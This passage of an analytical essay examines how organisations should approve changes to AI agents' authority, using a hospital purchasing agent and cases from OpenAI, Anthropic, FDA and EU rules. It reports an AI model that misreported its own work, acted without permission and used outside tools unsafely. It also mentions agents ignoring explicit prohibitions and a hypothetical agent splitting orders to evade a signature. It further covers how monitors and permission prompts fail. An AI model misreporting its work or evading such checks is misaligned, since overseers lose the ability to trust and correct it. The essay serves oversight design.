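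OpenAI reviews whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access at that stage. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation because it can't yet be confident in how the model will behave. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out, to test the barriers. At the next stage, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, employees can give a model access to the wider internet, Slack, OpenAI's code and its internal infrastructure. The company then depends more on the model's own behaviour and on live monitoring.

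Counting users would understate a model's authority at these stages. OpenAI has far fewer employees than customers, but those employees can connect a model to the systems that the company uses to build and run its other models. A review held only before public release would miss this step and anything that went wrong during research. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, happened during testing.

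It is less clear how many people have to agree. OpenAI writes that its Safety Advisory Group may review these determinations and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This wording doesn't require either body to act. The stages are a good trigger for approval, since everyone can tell when employees start using a model, but they don't show that several people must consent each time.

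OpenAI has refused at least one of these steps. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it told users about its work. According to the Wall Street Journal's account of the test results, quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even if that might be unsafe.

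The model had also become less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness. Jain told CBS News that there is a trade-off between staying within scope and persisting with a task when it becomes difficult. For the hospital, an agent that finds a way to buy gloves when the usual supplier has none is more helpful than one that gives up, but the same persistence could lead it to avoid a required signature by splitting an order.

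OpenAI handled this decision better than the sycophantic update in 2025, which it launched even though some expert testers had doubts. But refusing GPT-6.1 Astra was probably easier for OpenAI than refusing a model it badly needed would have been. thezvi notes that GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and that the company could skip an edition. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. An agent that misreports its own work is both dangerous and a bad product, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to refuse it.

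In a statement printed in The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Jain also said that development has to be safe inside the company, but that the bar is "extremely high" when OpenAI ships a model to users. A higher bar for release is reasonable because a mistake reaches more people and is harder to withdraw. The bar inside the company still should not be low, because a model may have access to more sensitive systems there.

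OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further and use it in later GPT-6 models. Further training is an ordinary way to correct a fault, but each resubmission gives an unsafe model another chance to pass review. Suppose a review wrongly passes an unsafe model 10% of the time. If a developer submits five unsafe versions and the reviews are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The panel should therefore see the earlier refusals and ask what the developer changed.

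### A new purpose: building the next model

Suppose the purchasing agent attributes 3% of orders to the wrong doctor. The supplies still arrive, so the errors hardly matter. If the hospital starts using the same records to decide which doctors are wasteful, an error could damage a doctor's career. The agent would be doing the same work, but the panel accepted its error rate for ordering supplies. EU law also attaches consequences to a change in an AI system's intended purpose.

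For an AI developer, the most consequential new purpose for a model may be research on the model's successors. A better model could help build a still better one, which could speed up the work again. In the extreme form of this recursive self-improvement, models would build their successors without people intervening or understanding the process. Tech Trenches, a software blog, relays findings that METR published in November 2026 after 11 weeks inside Anthropic. METR estimated that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that around 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI.

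For 14 days, Anthropic will not use a new model that advances the frontier for research aimed at improving future models. This waiting period begins when the company finishes training the model, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, so employees can use the new model immediately to look for security flaws but not to design a more capable successor. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that Anthropic may lengthen the period over time.

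Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days initially, and to let a qualified agency increase this substantially. The effect of a wait depends on how often new models appear. If a company finishes a new frontier model every six months, a 14-day wait keeps the newest one out of capability research for about 8% of the time, compared with 47% if it finishes one every month. With a 60-day wait and a new model every 60 days, the company would always be doing this research with an older model. The rule therefore has little effect while progress is slow and more as it accelerates, which is desirable in a rule meant to limit the pace of progress.

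The total delay would still be modest. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. By these estimates, a wait of 60 to 90 days for every incremental improvement, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14 days, applied throughout, would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. These figures come from a model of a process that nobody has observed, and Lifland stresses that they are highly uncertain.

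Lifland supports waiting periods but would make them longer. Anthropic's other measure is to postpone the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland calculates that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low. Research continues during the postponement. On these estimates, restricting what a company may do with a finished model slows progress more than delaying the start of one training run.

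### Who decides what counts as safety work?

The exemption is reasonable in principle, because making defenders wait two weeks to use a new model that is good at finding security flaws could leave the company less safe. But as the blog Tech Trenches objects, Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work and what counts as capability work, and nobody outside the company checks that it observes the 14-day wait. The blog compares the rule to the written instructions its author gives to coding agents, and says one of those agents twice ignored a prohibition in capital letters.

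Even someone with no stake in the answer would find it hard to separate safety work from other work. A tool that detects when training is going wrong can prevent dangerous behaviour and also save a failing training run. Teaching a model to follow instructions more closely makes it easier to control and more useful for research. An employee could honestly describe either project as safety work, and would have a reason to do so if the project would otherwise have to wait.

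Amodei's essay partly answers this by suggesting that an outside evaluator could judge the line. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who are supposed to have roughly the same access as employees. Tech Trenches acknowledges this suggestion but notes that the essay doesn't say anyone will record which projects used the new model, or publish the record. thezvi, who welcomed the commitment to evaluators, reports that AI companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property, and an evaluator can't judge the purpose of a project they can't see.

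An automatic log of every job that uses a new model during the waiting period would make the reply much stronger. Employees would state the purpose of each job, and the evaluator would read a sample and decide the doubtful cases. Anthropic could also make work that serves both purposes wait by default. This would delay some useful safety research by two weeks, which seems a small drawback compared with letting the company exempt its own projects. The drawback would be much larger if the period grew to 90 days.

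### Waiting and deciding

A waiting period delays a change without requiring anyone to agree to it. When the 14 days are over, Anthropic may use the model in capability research unless somebody decides otherwise. If the change required approval, it couldn't happen until the approvers said yes.

A waiting period is in some ways easier to enforce than a panel's approval. An auditor needs to know when training ended and what the company has used the model for since then, but doesn't have to judge whether the model is safe. An impatient executive can't make the period pass faster, whereas a panel can meet and approve a dangerous change in ten minutes. But a waiting period treats harmless and dangerous models alike, and it ends on the same day whether or not the company has used the time to test the model.

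Amodei's proposal would add a power to decide by letting the government block dangerous models. But a company could generally proceed unless the government acted, so a slow or understaffed agency would let changes through. If approval were required instead, a slow agency would hold up every change that needed it.

The standard for intervening matters too. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted to Congress a few weeks earlier. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could go to court to stop a model, and only if the threat was imminent and severe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. If the department had to prove that a disaster was imminent, a waiting period would often end before it had the evidence.

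The hospital could use a waiting period to collect evidence and then require a decision. Suppose the agent starts at a second hospital that places 400 orders a month. If people check every order for two weeks and find no serious errors in 200, the true error rate is probably below about 1.5%. After a month without serious errors, that limit falls to about 0.75%. The panel can decide how low the rate has to be and set the number of checked orders accordingly, so a hospital that places fewer orders would need a longer trial. Moura expects Waymo's expansion to work similarly and calls it "performance-based" rather than "time-based".

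A month of good orders would be weak evidence that the agent can resist fraud, because a fraudster may not try anything that month. The panel could therefore approve three hospitals at first, with a shared daily spending cap of 150,000 euros, and have staff send all three copies of the agent the same fake offers during the trial. The purchasing manager could connect each hospital once the previous one had passed its check. Adding a fourth hospital would require another panel vote.

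## Which changes can skip full approval, and how much review is too much?

The hospital's list of major changes is now so long that the panel could be meeting every week. If the panel has to review too much, it may approve dangerous changes because it has so little time for each. It could settle some changes in advance, such as a switch to the supplier's next model, since it already knows one is coming, but other changes can't wait for a meeting.

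### Approving a change before anyone makes it

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, can approve some changes before the manufacturer makes them. Many devices contain AI, such as software for finding tumours on scans, and manufacturers want to retrain it as they collect more data. Normally, each significant change needs its own authorisation. Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains that under a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer may instead make modifications that the FDA has already approved. The agency released guidance on these plans in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

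According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should describe the planned modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them, and assess their impact. Suppose the maker of the tumour software wants to retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner. The plan would name that modification and specify a test, perhaps on 2,000 scans not used to train the software, and an acceptance criterion, such as finding at least 92% of the tumours. The impact assessment might consider whether retraining could make the software worse at reading images from older scanners.

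If the retrained version finds only 90% of the tumours, the plan doesn't cover it. The maker can keep the old version, train another, or ask the FDA to authorise the 90% version through the ordinary process. It can't lower the criterion on its own, because the FDA approved the change on the condition that the new version found at least 92%. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* notes that the guidance also explains when a modification requires a new submission.

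ITIL's standard changes are also approved in advance, but staff know from repeated experience how those changes will turn out. The FDA approves a way of testing the retrained model because nobody knows how it will turn out.

The hospital could write a similar plan for new models from its present supplier.

| Part of the plan | For the purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| Planned change | A newer model from the same supplier, with the same tools, data, instructions and limits |
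| Tests | 400 past orders, 59 fake offers, and the tasks that the agent now passes to a person |
| Acceptance criteria | No more wrong orders than the model the panel last approved, no fake offer accepted, and no task completed that a person now does |
| Impact | Staff list what could go wrong and keep the old model ready for 30 days |
| If the model fails | Staff keep the old model and send the results to the panel |

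The newer model from the earlier example would fail the last criterion because it can register suppliers, so the panel would hear about it. An update that only made the model slightly better at reading catalogues would pass, and staff could install it the same day. The plan uses 59 fake offers because a model that falls for 5% of such offers would get through all 59 without falling for any only about 5% of the time.

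The panel has to describe the planned change narrowly, because a phrase like "updates that improve the agent's performance" would cover almost anything a proposer wanted. The plan should also limit how often staff may try again after a failure.

Plans that cover retraining have a further difficulty, because training the same model twice on the same data produces two different models through random variation, and one may be much worse. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) trained models to recognise invented information in other models' answers, using 36 training setups and running each 59 times. In one setup, the average score was 0.88, but 12 of the 59 models scored below the required 0.70. Of the 27 setups whose average met the requirement, 15 produced a model that fell short in more than one run in ten.

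An approver who looked only at the average would have accepted all 27. Choi and colleagues instead want whoever does the training to set the required score, the tolerable failure rate and the number of runs beforehand, and to record who accepted the risk and what will happen if the evidence falls short. A company needs 22 runs without a failure to show with 90% confidence that no more than 10% of runs fail, and 459 to show with 99% confidence that no more than 1% fail.

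A hospital could rarely afford 459 training runs, but it can test each retrained model before using it, and it needs to do so every time. If each retraining has a 5% chance of producing a bad model, a supplier that retrains nightly for a month has a 79% chance of producing at least one. The plan also has to name the training data. One of Choi and colleagues' setups never failed in 59 runs on questions and answers, but the same training procedure failed in 20 of 29 runs on dialogues.

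### The EU's exemption for foreseen changes

The EU's AI Act also treats changes that were assessed in advance differently from other changes. Before a high-risk system goes into use, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. According to *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026), a change is substantial if it was not foreseen in the original assessment and either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. This test is separate from the one-third compute criterion for general-purpose models.

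The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's introductory explanation, is broader in that it refers to any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. A provider could honestly argue that a new operating system had not affected compliance, but would find it harder to argue that it couldn't have. Recitals only help people interpret the Act's binding articles, so a court would have to decide how much the difference matters.

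The recital treats a system whose purpose has changed as a new system. If a company sold software for ranking job applicants and then offered it to employers for choosing whom to dismiss, the company would need a new assessment even if the code had not changed.

The duty also applies if the modified system stays with the organisation already using it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, a law firm's copy of the provision. For systems that keep learning after they go into use, changes to the system and its performance aren't substantial modifications if the provider had already determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

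The EU's exemption for foreseen changes resembles the FDA's approach, but the FDA must authorise a manufacturer's plan, while many providers of high-risk systems in the EU may carry out the conformity assessment themselves. A company can then decide both which changes to foresee and, later, whether a particular change was among them. A hospital that copied the EU's exemption should therefore have the panel approve the list of foreseen changes.

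No provider has to follow these rules for high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, amended the Act partly because technical standards and national assessment bodies were late. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Until then, regulators will rarely have to decide what "foreseen" means in practice.

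### Does drift count as foreseen?

A system that keeps learning can change a great deal without anyone deciding to change it. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, describes an AI system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. When a respiratory disease breaks out among older people, the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month on new patient data. It also adds rules to reduce unfairness between age groups and a feature that explains each decision. The hospital's engineers make further changes without the provider's supervision. The system stays as accurate as before, but its explanations become useless to doctors, and many doctors believe it is no longer the system that passed the assessment.

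The article exempts changes in performance only if the provider determined them in advance. This wording supports requiring the documentation to state how far the system's behaviour may move, as well as that the system will learn from new patients. The provider might reply that it had foreseen the changes because it documented that the system would learn, but if that were enough, one sentence could exempt every possible change.

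On the stricter reading, the nightly retraining could be exempt if its results stayed within the documented limits. The new fairness rules and explanations are harder to exempt because people designed them, rather than the system adapting automatically, so the documentation would have to mention them separately. The hospital engineers' changes weren't the provider's. Ferrario reaches a similar conclusion by asking whether the system still has the same function and meets the same standards to the same degree. Accuracy was only one of those standards, so a plan that set limits on accuracy alone would have let the explanations get worse.

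Agents that save notes from earlier work raise the same problem less visibly. Nannini and colleagues report that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on agents whose behaviour changes while they run.

The hospital can still set its own limits. Suppose the purchasing agent keeps notes on which suppliers deliver late. The panel expects this to change the agent's preferences, so it allows each supplier's share of orders to move by up to 10 percentage points from the baseline. If one supplier's share rises from 30% to 45%, the change is larger than the panel foresaw, whether the cause is good service or a misleading email. Staff would then clear the notes or take the matter to the panel.

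A foreseen change can still confuse people who use the system. Ferrario and Hatherley call it "update opacity" when a user can't tell why the same input now gives a different answer. A pharmacist who has learned that the agent orders saline a week early may stop checking the stock, and a new model that orders two days early could then leave a ward short. Telling users about every update would make the important ones easy to miss, so they also propose thresholds for when to notify users. For some pre-approved changes, a short message to the right people is enough.

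### Emergency changes

Most emergency changes should restrict the agent. Any purchasing clerk should be able to stop it, disconnect its email or lower its spending limit at any hour without approval. An unnecessary stop may delay some deliveries, but waiting for a second approver while the agent pays a fraudster could cost far more.

The hospital will rarely need to give the agent more freedom in an emergency, because people can do the agent's work. If a flood closes a supplier's warehouse on a Saturday night and the hospital needs breathing equipment for 12,000 euros, the duty manager can sign that one order without changing the mandate. The hospital would have to change the mandate only if urgent orders arrived faster than people could sign them.

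The panel should decide beforehand who may act alone in such a case. As a precedent, Section 50.54(x) of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) rules lets a company depart from its nuclear plant's licence conditions or technical specifications in an emergency if the public needs immediate protection and no permitted action would obviously protect it equally well. One licensed senior operator's approval is enough, but it must come before the departure. If the departure involves the technical specifications, the company must also notify the NRC within an hour.

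The hospital could let the duty manager raise the agent's limit to at most 20,000 euros for 48 hours. The software would notify the panel at once and restore the old limit after 48 hours unless two panel members had agreed to an extension. The panel should review the change within a few days even if the old limit is back, because the agent may have placed bad orders while the limit was higher. The emergency limit should not become the new baseline.

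An emergency route can gradually become the usual one. If the panel takes three weeks to approve a change and the duty manager takes ten minutes, staff will start to describe more of their changes as urgent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has offered users a similar shortcut, a setting that skips all permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as unsafe in most situations, and the command for it contains the word "dangerously". Yet Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in this mode. Some of those sessions may have run in isolated environments, where skipping the requests is much safer, but it is unlikely that all of them did.

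The hospital can look for the same habit by counting how many changes are made as emergencies. If it is one in fifty, the duty manager's power is probably working as intended, but if it is one in three, either staff are avoiding the panel or the panel is too slow for ordinary needs. After each emergency, reviewers should ask whether the change could have waited for two panel members to answer the phone. If it could, the better remedy is to let two members approve urgent requests by phone, so that staff have less reason to act alone.

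### Evidence that review can be excessive

The best-known evidence against heavy approval procedures comes from software companies. For *Accelerate* (2019), DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, surveyed people who build and run software about how their organisations work. DORA's *Survey Questions* includes statements such as "All significant changes must be approved by a senior manager prior to implementation". The researchers compared the answers with how quickly and reliably each respondent's organisation delivered software.

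Respondents whose organisations required formal approval from an outside body, such as a change advisory board or a senior manager, were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. More approvals were associated with a slower process, larger and less frequent releases, and more failures, probably because changes pile up while they wait. If staff release thirty changes at once and something breaks, they have thirty possible causes to investigate. A hospital panel that met once a quarter would create similar batches of new models, tools and instructions.

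These results come from a single survey, so they cannot show whether the approvals or the poor performance came first. DORA notes that organisations often respond to bad releases by adding approvals, which would produce the same correlation even if the approvals did no harm. DORA also counts speed as part of performance, and an extra approval step almost inevitably reduces speed. The report's account of earlier research is confusing. It describes heavy approval as "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which literally means that heavier approval went with fewer failures, but the rest of the passage implies the opposite.

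DORA recruited respondents through mailing lists and social media, and asked them to pass the survey on. It acknowledges that they probably came from organisations familiar with DevOps, an approach that favours frequent, automated releases. People who have chosen that approach may already dislike approval boards. A company's rate of failed changes also doesn't show how serious the failures were, so a board that prevented one disaster in ten years but allowed as many small faults as before would look useless in this survey.

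DORA recommends that colleagues review each other's changes during development, with automated tests to catch errors early, and that boards stop approving individual changes. This is reasonable for software that staff can repair within an hour, but less so for changes to an AI agent's authority to spend money or send confidential data, where a mistake may be irreversible. The survey also found that respondents who knew the steps for getting a change approved, and were confident of a timely answer, were 1.8 times more likely to be in the highest-performing group. The same doubts about cause apply, but this finding is easier to act on, because a clear procedure takes little effort and doesn't require the hospital to give up any review.

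The best figures on how too many requests affect reviewers are from Anthropic. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, which is close to Amazon's figure for Kiro and up from the 93% in Anthropic's earlier post. As with Kiro, that rate alone proves little. Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent on coding tasks and, at some point, each received a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

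Anthropic published these results to promote an automated check that replaces most of the requests. The check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Those who got through 50 requests may have clicked fastest from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the fall.

Fatigue wasn't the whole problem, because even testers who had seen few requests missed 83% of the dangerous commands. An organisation that only reduces the number of requests would still have reviewers who don't understand what they are approving. The form of the request probably matters as well. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to run a command. They may reject a plan only because they want the work done differently, so this doesn't prove that they notice more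 dangers, but it does show that they don't approve everything automatically. A proposal to change an agent's mandate is more like a plan than a command if staff explain what the agent will be able to do afterwards.

### How wide should the trigger be?

Suppose staff propose 1,000 changes, of which 20 are dangerous. The hospital can set a narrow or broad trigger for panel review, and a broad one leaves the panel less time for each change.

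| | Narrow trigger | Broad trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous changes sent to the panel | 18 | about 20 |
| Harmless changes sent to the panel | 98 | 392 |
| Share of dangerous changes the panel catches | 80% | 50% |
| Dangerous changes stopped | about 14 | about 10 |

The broad trigger sends almost every dangerous change to the panel, yet about four more go ahead than under the narrow trigger, because the tired panel approves half of the dangerous changes it sees. This result depends on the panel's catch rate falling from 80% to 50%. The narrow trigger stops 18 × 0.8, or 14.4, dangerous changes. For the broad trigger to do better, the panel would need to catch more than 14.4 of 20, or 72%. The catch rate can therefore fall by at most eight percentage points before the broad trigger lets more dangerous changes through than the narrow one.

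The 80% and 50% are invented, but a fall is plausible. If panel members have 200 hours a year for reviews, they can spend about an hour and three quarters on each change under the narrow trigger and half an hour under the broad one. The fall in Anthropic's experiment was proportionally larger, from 17% to 5%, but those testers clicked through dozens of requests in a sitting. The panel would consider about eight changes a week under the broad trigger, so its members might have to hurry but still review carefully enough to catch 75%.

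The hospital could also pay for more reviewers. With about three and a half times as many hours, the panel could spend as long on each change as before and might still catch 80%. It would then stop 16 dangerous changes instead of 14.4, so the 296 extra reviews would stop 1.6 more, or one for every 185 reviews. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a dangerous change would do. It probably isn't worthwhile for a limit on glove orders, but it might be for access to the payroll system.

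The narrow trigger may also catch less than its designers expect. If it sends only 12 of the 20 dangerous changes to the panel, the panel stops 9.6, slightly fewer than under the broad trigger. An auditor can roughly estimate how many dangerous changes the trigger misses by sampling the minor ones.

The comparison so far treats all dangerous changes as equally bad. Suppose the narrow trigger misses two changes because nobody thought to list anything so unusual, and that each would cost 5 million euros, while the other 18 would cost 100,000 each. Under the narrow trigger, both expensive changes go ahead, along with an average of 3.6 cheaper ones, for a total of about 10.4 million euros. Under the broad trigger, one expensive change and nine cheaper ones go ahead on average, for a total of 5.9 million. The broad trigger is better whenever each missed change would cost more than 5.4 times as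 much as each of the others.

The hospital could avoid some of this trade-off with a quick first check, as Anthropic does in Claude Code's automated check. A fast filter flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in ordinary use and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones in a set of 52 real cases. A slower second check of only the flagged actions reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

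At the hospital, a trained officer could spend ten minutes on each of the 412 changes that the broad trigger selects, which would take about 69 hours. If the officer forwarded 19 of the 20 dangerous changes and a quarter of the harmless ones, the panel would receive 117 changes, almost the same number as under the narrow trigger. At a catch rate of 80%, the panel would stop 15.2 dangerous changes, only slightly more than the narrow trigger's 14.4. That advantage disappears if the officer forwards 18 dangerous changes instead of 19, so the officer should forward anything that seems doubtful.

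All these choices depend on the share of dangerous changes the panel catches, which the hospital can measure with a version of Anthropic's experiment. Over a year, an auditor could submit 20 invented proposals that a careful panel ought to reject. If the panel approved one, the auditor would withdraw it before staff acted on it. Panel members would know about the test but not which proposals were invented. A panel that catches 80% of dangerous changes would catch 12 or fewer of the 20 only about 3% of the time, while one that catches 50% would do so about 87% of the time. The test would be worse at distinguishing 80% from 72%, so the hospital should widen the trigger for review gradually and repeat the test as the number of reviews rises.
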